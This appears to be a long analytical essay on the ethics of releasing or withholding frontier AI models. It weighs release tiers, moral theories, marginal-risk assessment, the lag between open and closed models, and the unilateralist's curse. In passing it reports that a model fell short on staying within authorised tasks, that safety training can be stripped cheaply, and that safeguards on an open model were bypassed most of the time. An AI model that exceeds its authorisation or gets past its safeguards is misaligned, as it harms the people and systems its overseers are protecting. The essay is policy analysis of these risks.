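# Releasing or withholding powerful AI models: judging the choice by its consequences and by prudence

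## The decision and the standards for judging it

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would not release a new AI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the tasks users had authorised and telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

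Every developer that finishes a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, has to decide whether to release it and, if so, to whom, when, and with what safeguards. The decision is difficult because these models are dual-use. The same skill that helps an engineer find and close a security hole can help an attacker break in. Developers have mostly made this decision by themselves. When Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models, surveyed release practices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she found no standards body that could define a responsible release.

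A decision not to release a model also leaves open whether the developer will keep using it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected to build it into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* adds that OpenAI still means to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

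### From no use to open weights

Solaiman describes release as a gradient of six levels, rather than the choice between open and closed that people often argue about. She based the levels on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a web page or chat window, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and code are released with the model. A slightly different division suits the disputes of 2026 better, because her "fully closed" level includes both a model that nobody runs and a model that the developer runs all day for its own research. The difference between those two cases has since become one of the main points of dispute.

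| Option | Who gains access | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use at all | Nobody | There is nothing to withdraw, and the developer can change its mind later |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and automated systems | Yes, if the developer is willing to give up its own use |
| Chosen partners | Organisations the developer has vetted | Yes, if the developer hosts the model; doubtful if partners hold copies |
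| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who signs up, except for the uses that filters block | Yes, for future use |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download the model's trained parameters and find the hardware to run them | No |

In a staged release, Solaiman's second level, a developer moves from one entry in this table to another over time. OpenAI did this in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months.

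Developers can withdraw access in the middle rows because they keep the weights and let people use the model only remotely. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement in *Structured access* and gave the developer two tasks, which are to restrict how people use the system and to stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. OpenAI's original release of GPT-3 through a programming interface was an early example. Withdrawing access stops only future use, so a company that closes an account cannot recall a working exploit the account holder has already produced.

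The partners row is the least secure. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share material within their own circles, where the developer cannot monitor them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to release the weights later, but they leaked within 12 days.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses almost every means of intervention at once. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down, but a publisher of weights can do none of these. Others can also easily remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter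 Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing. A safety test of the published model is therefore little evidence of how safe modified versions will be. Toh and Jain argue for a scheme in which regulators would decide who gets which tier of model, but they acknowledge that open weights allow private use, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a handful of firms.

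Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Some use the term only when nobody outside the developing organisation can use the system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and includes any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. It keeps the term "unreleased models" for those that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can access. The distinction matters because a company can sell a model and also give it extensive access to the company's own servers, so a decision about public access does not settle the question of internal access. Outsiders also know far less about how companies decide on internal access, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*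 (2026), which cites researchers who suspect that companies' internal rules for these decisions may be largely absent.

A developer can move down the table at any time, but it cannot move back up from the bottom row. This gives people with very different moral views some reason for caution, but it doesn't establish when they should stop being cautious.

### One release under different theories

Asking whether a real release was right makes the theories easier to tell apart. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public. The company had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that by Anthropic's account what had changed was the guardrails. The service blocks requests in risky areas such as biology and cybersecurity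 and in most cases passes them to an older, weaker model. In early data, Fable 5 gave all the answers itself in at least 95% of sessions, though Anthropic conceded that some harmless requests would also be blocked.

Consequentialists hold that whether to release a model depends only on the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the standard form, act consequentialism, as the view that an act is right if and only if the total good it produces, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act available to the agent. In the classic version, everyone's good counts equally, so a stranger whose hospital loses its records counts as much as a paying customer.

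A public release can do more good than harm and still be the wrong choice, if a better option is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public release brings 100 units of benefit and a 1% chance of a disaster that does 5,000 units of harm. Its expected value is 100 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 50. If giving the model only to chosen partners brings 60 units of benefit and a 0.1% chance of the same disaster, its expected value is 60 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 55, so the partners-only release is better. For Fable 5, the verdict would depend on how well the blocks work and on what a partners-only release would have achieved. If the public release does have the higher expected value, a consequentialist has to say that withholding the model would have been wrong, which is a stronger claim than most defenders of the release would make.

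Consequentialists can count goods other than pleasure and money, and many value knowledge, freedom or fairness for their own sake. Someone who fears that a few companies will hold too much power, the first consideration on Solaiman's list, can count that risk against withholding a model.

"Rule-based" ethics is an awkward label because it covers people who agree about following rules but disagree about why. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* treats the split between judging acts by such rules and judging them directly by their results as perhaps the most important division among utilitarians, the consequentialists for whom the good is well-being. A rule consequentialist would judge the release of Fable 5 by the rule it falls under.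 Suppose the best general rule is that no developer sells a model with dangerous hacking skills until outsiders have tried to break its safeguards. Anthropic said that it had tested its filters extensively. If the testers were all its own employees, the release would break the rule and would be wrong even if no harm came of it.

Deontologists do not base their moral rules on results. In the most familiar versions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are forbidden however much good they would do, and nobody may make one even to prevent other people from making several of the same kind. Critics find it paradoxical to forbid an act even when it would reduce the number of such acts. Whether deontologists would object to releasing Fable 5 depends largely on which duty they have in mind. If Anthropic had promised to keep such models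 from the public, the promise would weigh against release whatever the benefits. The duty not to harm gives a less obvious answer, because many deontologists distinguish causing an evil from enabling another person to cause it. Under that distinction, a developer whose model is used by a criminal to attack a hospital has only enabled the attack. If the strict prohibition covers only causing harm, good enough results can justify the release. People who think the distinction is morally trivial will take this surprisingly permissive conclusion as evidence for their view.

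Rights-based theories begin with the people an action affects. One influential version holds that people have a right not to be used, without their consent, as a means to benefit others. This right explains why almost everyone condemns a surgeon who kills one healthy patient so that his organs can save five. It applies less well to a model release. If a thief empties someone's bank account with Fable 5's help, the victim was not a means to anything that Anthropic's honest customers gained, because they would have gained just as much without the theft. A broader right not to bear a serious risk that others impose for their own benefit would cover this case. Someone who believes in that right would object to the release unless the people at risk had some say in it, perhaps through law.

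The same theories disagree most sharply about withholding. On a libertarian view of rights, nobody has a right to be aided, so a company that withholds a useful model wrongs none of the people it could have helped. For a consequentialist, the benefits those people lose are the main reason against withholding it. Much of the argument about release is over whether delaying a discovery by two years injures the patients who needed it or only denies them a benefit that nobody owed them.

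### Judging an act and making a decision

Someone who believes that only results matter can still decide by a method other than adding up results. The classic utilitarian Jeremy Bentham did not expect anyone to run his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement, and Henry Sidgwick, another classic utilitarian, held that people need not consciously aim at the end that makes an act right. Philosophers now distinguish a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method a person follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return makes a stock investment good, but the best way to pick one may be to buy an index fund.

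For AI models, such a method might be a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or halt. A developer that cares only about results could adopt one because it expects to miscalculate when deciding case by case, especially as a launch date approaches.

This firm resembles a rule consequentialist but is not one, and the difference appears when following the rule leads to a worse outcome. If the firm obeys its threshold and withholds a model that would have done only good, an act consequentialist says the withholding was wrong, though the method that led to it was right. A rule consequentialist says the withholding was right, provided the threshold belongs to the best set of rules. A deontologist may agree that it was right, because the firm had given its word. All three would have advised the same behaviour beforehand,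 which is why people with incompatible moral theories can sign the same safety policy.

Some critics of the separation say that a theory loses its force if it implies that people should not consult it. The usual reply is that people still use the standard to choose between methods of deciding and to revise those methods with experience. Another objection comes from Sidgwick's suggestion that an elite who calculate better might use the utilitarian method while everyone else follows ordinary rules. A company that binds its competitors' judgement with rules but trusts its own would be making a similar claim about itself, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

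The language of an announcement is a poor guide to the theory behind it. In a statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, Jain referred to a "bar", which suggests a fixed rule, and to a "trade off" between staying within authorised limits and avoiding laziness when a task meets resistance, which suggests weighing. Either a consequentialist with a settled method or someone who regards the bar as a duty to users could have said all of this.

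### Foresight and blame

The actual results of a decision come after it, often long after. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes, killing the teenager. If actual consequences determine whether an act is right, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this and call it blameless wrongdoing, because she had good motives and could not have foreseen the crash. Others conclude that rightness must depend on the consequences the agent foresaw, or on those the agent could reasonably have foreseen.

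The difference between these standards matters for AI developers. If Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he did not look at it, he did not foresee the harm, but he easily could have by paying attention. A developer that skips a test for dangerous abilities is in the same position, and ignorance is a poor excuse. Bob's young son Don, who has never learned that rotten meat makes people ill, is harder to blame for serving it, even though any better-informed person would have expected the result.

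The most defensible rule is therefore to blame a decision-maker for harms it foresaw or should have foreseen, but not for harms that nobody in its position could have predicted. *Consequentialism* (2020), an encyclopaedia article on Bates College's website, similarly argues that calling an act wrong implies blame, and that people can judge one another only by what someone can know and foresee. How much a developer should have foreseen depends partly on its own choices. Solaiman observes that developers probably understand their own systems best, but that understanding the wider effects takes a mix of disciplines rarely found in one organisation. A company that could have consulted outside experts but chose not to therefore cannot use Don's excuse of ignorance.

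The distinction also keeps us from judging cautious decisions by hindsight. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019. When it published the model that November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Vincent quotes this statement in *Open Source AI*, in a teaching case about the release. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is evidence about how accurate the original fear was, but it does not show that OpenAI was at fault for acting on that fear, since it had to choose before the evidence existed. By the same reasoning, a developer deserves no credit for judgement when a careless release happens to end well.

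Courts and ordinary opinion often hold that when one person's free choice comes between an act and a harm, the person who made that choice caused the harm. A consequentialist who adopted this notion of cause could leave most criminal misuse of a model out of the consequences of releasing it, but traditional consequentialists count everything that would not have happened without the release. In a survey Solaiman cites, about half of natural language processing researchers held professionals responsible for downstream misuse. When a company's own tests predict the misuse, the criminal's choice seems a weak defence for the company, which may bear less blame than the criminal but still a good deal.

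### Two meanings of "prudential"

Commentators call release decisions prudent or imprudent all the time, and the word has two meanings that can pull in opposite directions.

In its older sense, prudence is practical wisdom. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, described it as a capacity to reason truly about what to do where human good and harm are at stake. It deals with particular circumstances, so it takes experience, and a young person can excel at geometry and still lack it. He distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, because prudence requires a good one. Thomas Aquinas, in the *Summa Theologiae*, called it right reason about things to be done. He divided it into parts that a release committee could use almost as a checklist, including memory of what happened before, willingness to learn from others, foresight, attention to circumstances, and caution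 about evils that come mixed with goods. He also recognised a political form of prudence, directed at the good of a whole community.

In much modern writing, "prudential" refers more narrowly to what serves the agent's own interests over time. In this sense, the risk of a scandal that would hurt the company is a prudential reason to withhold a model, and waiting customers are a prudential reason to release it.

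Nolan notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but calling the release "prudent" could mean either that Anthropic had judged the dangers well or that it had looked after its share price. It is clearer to use "prudence" only for practical judgement and to call a firm's pursuit of its own advantage self-interest. Prudence in this sense is compatible with the moral theories, since consequentialists need it to estimate results and people who follow rules need it to see which rule applies to a new case.

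### The main cases

- February to November 2019, GPT-2: OpenAI withholds its full language model, publishes it in stages, then releases all of it.
- April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview: Anthropic confines the model to Project Glasswing, a programme for cybersecurity defenders.
- 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5: Anthropic opens a model of the same class to the public with filters, and gives Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners.
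- Mid-2026, GPT-5.6: OpenAI's generation of models before GPT-6.
- 28 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Astra: OpenAI cancels the planned public release and keeps the base model for later work.
- November 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic: Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest systems.

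## What one developer's release changes when others may release too

A consequentialist judges a release by comparing what would happen with it to what would happen without it. People often overlook that, without the release, other companies would still build models, criminals would still use the tools they already have, and a rival might publish something similar within months. Harms and benefits that would have happened anyway don't count in judging the release.

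Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds. The term became central to the dispute over open weights after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security.

### Marginal risk, step by step

The assessment has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, and the one on using AI to find security holes in software automatically shows what each step involves.

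1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a team that a government pays.
2. Establish how much of the threat exists without open models. Attackers have long had "fuzzers", programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, and free kits such as Metasploit.
3. List the defences that already exist. Companies layer their security so that one hole does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders who report bugs.
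4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk that remains after those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, for instance by running the same models on their own code.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to security holes in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for holes with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They found considerable marginal risk in their other case, sexual images of real people made without consent. Photo editing had made such images possible for years, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. But people could tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and no good defence was in sight. The developer cannot recall the weights in either case, so that fact alone cannot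 determine how dangerous an open release is.

They also scored seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had added to the danger, though this did not make them wrong. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor said they had found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. One of their examples was a RAND experiment in which people with access to language models did no better at planning a biological attack than people with only the internet.

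The finding about security holes explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026 there was reason to doubt the first and third assumptions. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, had published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build a complete working attack on its own and that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making unguarded rivals look dangerous, but they also cite a US government assessment that ranks GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable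 open-weight model. Anyone who repeated step 4 today would have to record a different answer from the one of 2024, although the method itself has held up better.

The framework has other limits. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) recommends it for comparing AI-assisted search with ordinary web search, but notes that it gives steps without exact criteria. Two assessors could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether the extra risk is too high. Kapoor and colleagues say that it cannot settle whether to release a model, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefit and leaves out the downsides of not releasing. It also covers only harms that somebody has already thought of.

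The estimated risk of a release depends on what it is compared with. The same open-weight model may add a great deal of risk compared with no model, somewhat less compared with a hosted service whose filters sometimes fail, and almost none compared with a rival's equally capable weights that are already online. All three estimates can be correct, but the one that matters for the decision compares release with what would happen if the developer withheld the model, which usually means predicting what competitors will do.

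### What a delay is worth

Suppose a developer has finished a model and expects a rival to release an equally capable one after *L* months. Until then, releasing the model would do harm *h* and good *b* each month. If the developer withholds it, people avoid *h* and lose *b* for *L* months. After that the rival's model does the same harm and the same good in both futures, so the later months cancel out. Suppose also that people use the delay to prepare, perhaps by repairing software, and that this leaves a lasting gain *R*. Withholding is then worth

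*L*(*h* − *b*) + *R*.

A positive result favours withholding and a negative one favours release. The numbers below are hypothetical and can be in any unit that makes harm and good comparable.

| Monthly harm *h* | Monthly good *b* | Lag *L* in months | Gain from preparation *R* | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −8 |
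| 6 | 8 | 7 | 0 | −14 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | 12 | −2 |

Without preparation, the length of the lag doesn't affect whether a developer should withhold. It only multiplies the monthly difference between harm and good, so a developer that has the sign of that difference wrong makes a bigger mistake the longer its lead. The result is also very sensitive to *h*, the input that people know least about. Lowering *h* from 10 to 9 halves the value of withholding, and lowering it to 8 eliminates that value. Most of *h* may come from a small chance of a very large attack, which nobody can estimate to within 20%.

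When the model does more good than harm, only preparation can justify a delay. If *h* is 6 and the lag is four months, *R* must exceed 8 for withholding to be worthwhile. If *R* is 12, withholding is worthwhile only for a lag of up to six months, because honest users lose a net 2 units every month while the gain from preparing stays fixed. A long lead can therefore be a reason to release, contrary to what many people would expect.

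A fixed *R* is a simplification. Preparation probably gains more from a longer delay, at least until defenders have closed the worst holes, and if each extra month adds more than 2 units, a longer lag favours withholding again. *R* is also close to zero if nobody outside the company can use the model to prepare, which is why some propose giving defenders timed access. And a repair helps only once it reaches users. Until then, publishing it can show attackers where the hole is. A report of October 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but not yet in users' copies, into working attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

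### How long the lag is

*L* is the best measured of the four inputs, at least where the rival is an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open model available with earlier models and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the average gap is six months. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

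These figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Leading companies also don't release some of their most capable models, so the estimate cannot include them. For anyone using *L* to decide on a new model, the published gap may also be too short because it starts when a closed model reaches the public, while a developer's lead starts when it finishes the model, which may be months earlier.

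A later estimate shows how much the gap between open and closed models depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A developer worried about misuse should use the 93-day figure, since a criminal can download whichever model is best.

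General ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber skills separately in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, on which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from attacks on simulated company networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and the networks had no active defenders.

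AISI also warned that these results could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. For a while it looked as if they would not. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. GLM-5.3 followed about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues describe it as having strong abilities of the same kind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, estimates a slightly longer gap.

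Current estimates of the lag therefore run from about three months for general ability to six or seven for cyber skills. They could rise, since Chinese companies build many of the strongest open models and face tighter American controls on computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that these controls and other obstacles might stretch the companies' lag to nine months. That figure is a guess in the trade press, and all of these figures describe past averages or particular models, so rivals could take anywhere from two months to a year to match the next large jump.

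### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Some commentators had concluded that withholding was pointless well before GLM-5.3 appeared. Uren (2026) wrote *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned organisations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. He thought the agencies no longer believed these abilities could be kept in benign hands.

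He was right about the direction, but "moot" is too strong. In June the best open model was still several months behind Mythos Preview, and the calculation multiplies the length of that gap. Keeping an ability from attackers until autumn can be valuable even if defenders cannot keep it from them for ever.

The argument does hold when a rival is about to release a model that is equally capable in the dangerous respect, in a form just as open to misuse, and would do so whatever the first developer chose. *L* is then close to zero, and so is anything people could gain by preparing. But the value of withholding is then zero, so the choice makes no difference either way. A developer that uses the argument to leave out the harm of its release must also leave out the benefits, since the rival would have supplied those too. In practice, companies often subtract the harm that others would have done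 but count the full benefit as their own. Once both are subtracted, little may remain beyond the company's own revenue.

The developer might answer that its version would be safer than the rival's and would draw users away from it. This is plausible for ordinary users, who prefer a convenient service and may come to less harm on a well-guarded one. The argument is weaker for criminals, who have a reason to prefer the unguarded model and may also find it cheaper. In AISI's tests, an attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which did noticeably worse.

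A release may also let a rival release its own model sooner, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports a wide belief that Chinese laboratories have made much of their progress this way, though several of the leading ones deny it. It also lists American companies' new defences against distillation among the reasons Chinese laboratories may fall further behind. If the belief is true, a company that opens its model to the public also gives its competitors outputs to train on.

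This can reverse the verdict. In the earlier case, a release does 6 units of harm and 8 of good a month, so withholding for four months is worth −8. Suppose the release lets the rival finish two months sooner, and the rival's model has no safeguards and adds a net 5 units of harm a month from the day it appears. The release then causes 10 more units of harm, and withholding is worth 2. Nobody knows how large this effect is. An announcement alone can have some of it, because a rival that learns that something is possible, and roughly how well it works, knows where to put its effort.

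Some philosophers would reject the argument even where the facts support it. In an example that Bernard Williams published in 1973, George, a chemist who badly needs work but opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job at a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A simple consequentialist would tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others do. A company has less claim than George to the personal integrity that Williams wanted to protect, but its engineers have as much as he does, and a few of them may find the example persuasive. A consequentialist would answer that George's refusal does not help the people whom the more zealous chemist's weapons will kill.

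### The rising baseline

Another problem appears when many developers reason this way in turn. Suppose they all accept a release if it adds no more than 3 units of harm a year to the existing level, and ten companies then each release a model that adds 2 units. Every release passes the test because each company counts the harm from earlier releases as part of the existing level, but together the releases add 20 units of harm a year.

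Jonathan Glover described something close to this in 1975. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

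One remedy is to fix the baseline, so that everyone measures against the world as it was at a certain date. This makes sense only as a rule for the whole group, which is why people who want a fixed baseline usually argue for common limits. In the example, the second release would then fail because it brings the total to 4. Kapoor and colleagues leave room for this approach, since they allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines as well as the present one. But the moving baseline correctly describes what the second company's own decision changes. The first model's harm is already there, so the company could reasonably object that holding back would prevent only 2 units of harm while giving up all the good its own model would do.

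Consequentialists can still do better than the ten companies did. The first company to release should have asked what its release would lead others to do. If it could foresee that nine competitors would see its release as normal and follow, part of the harm they caused is a consequence of its own choice. Two companies make the same mistake when each plans to release because it expects the other to. Each may be predicting the other correctly, yet neither would release if it could count on the other to wait.

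### Safety policies that follow competitors

Several developers have written a version of this reasoning into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says the company may lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a system that has the capability but lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

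In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company took them. It wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause, it had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, and promised that it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Meta reached a similar position in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 by reserving the highest level of risk for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes a model if a competitor's can do the same.

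OpenAI's conditions are the most careful of these, and GLM-5.3 is a good test of them. The promise to stay more protective than the other developer means little when attackers get past that developer's safeguards most of the time, because filters that failed half the time might still qualify. The condition about overall risk is much stricter. If GLM-5.3 is as capable as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier, it makes possible only the harm that those older models could do. A newer and stronger model with weak filters would add risk of its own, and a company that applied the condition honestly could not use GLM-5.3 to excuse releasing it. But the company itself judges whether it meets the condition, just when a competitor has gained an advantage over it.

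### The unilateralist's curse

The date of a rival's release, treated so far as fixed, depends on someone's decision to release. When several developers can release, the one most willing to do so sets the date for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

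A dangerous model may be released even if no developer is reckless or selfish. Suppose that five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, independently of the others. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. With ten developers, it is about 65%. To bring the risk for five developers down to 10%, each would have to be wrong only about 2% of the time.

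This result depends heavily on the assumption that developers make mistakes independently. They read the same research and run similar tests, so their mistakes tend to coincide. If they always made the same mistakes, the group would be no more likely to go wrong than any one member, and the probability would stay at 0.1. The real probability presumably lies between 0.1 and the figure for independent mistakes, and it rises as more companies learn to build such models.

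Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose three remedies. The first is for the members of the group to share their evidence and talk before anyone acts, which is the least controversial remedy but also the hardest for competitors with trade secrets. If that fails, a developer that is alone in thinking a release safe can treat its isolation as evidence that it is wrong. For example, if the release was initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and five developers each independently judge correctly nine times in ten, then when four say unsafe and one says safe, the odds are 729 to 1 that the four are right. The third remedy is more demanding. A developer could defer to the group even while convinced that the group is wrong, for example by accepting a majority vote. Under the same assumptions, a majority of the five would wrongly approve a dangerous release less than 1% of the time.

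Deferring to the other developers can be a mistake, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. Those odds of 729 to 1 assume that the four others reached their views separately. If all four relied on the same flawed test, their agreement should count as one opinion, and if the fifth developer ran a better test, it may be the only one with anything to add. A group that always overrules such a member will miss discoveries and fail to correct its errors. It is also hard to tell why a company has not released its model. It may think the model is dangerous, but it may also be short of computing power or waiting for its lawyers. A developer ought to find out why its competitors have not released before it counts their inaction as four votes against release.

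The case for deferring is therefore strongest when the others have examined the same question with independent evidence and when nobody can undo the step, as with publishing weights. It is much weaker for a hosted service that the developer can close next week. GLM-5.3 partly fits the pattern. According to Fasano and colleagues, the other frontier models came with meaningful safeguards and this one did not, so one company's choice changed what everyone has to defend against. Zhipu may still have judged correctly, since defenders can use the model too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. The unilateralist's curse explains why the most permissive judgement prevails, but does not show that it is wrong.

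Whether withholding suffers from the same curse depends on whether any one of several developers can impose it alone. If five developers have equivalent models that would do more good than harm, one overcautious company can't keep the benefits from the public, because the other four can supply them. If each developer independently has a 0.1 chance of withholding by mistake, the probability that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. If only one developer has the model, its excessive caution does deprive everyone of the benefits until a rival catches up, but that is the ordinary risk of one decision-maker being wrong, and having more developers with the model would not increase it.

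When several parties each hold a veto, every added party makes it more likely that a model will be wrongly withheld. Suppose a release needs the approval of a company's safety team, its board, a government tester, an outside auditor and the cloud company that will host the model, and that each has an independent 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing a model that should be released. The probability that at least one of them blocks it is about 0.41. The extra approvers do guard against a rash release, and the same five can at least correct a mistaken refusal when they meet again.

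## Giving defenders access first

Delaying a model's public release is more useful if defenders can use the model to prepare. In a pre-release, the developer therefore gives the model first to selected users, usually people who defend computer systems, and opens it to the public after they have had time to make repairs. Anthropic took the first step in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, and most of the evidence about how defenders use a head start comes from that case.

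### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, describes a 24-hour review before that date, the company's first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage its systems. A small team then set the model to search widely used software for security flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

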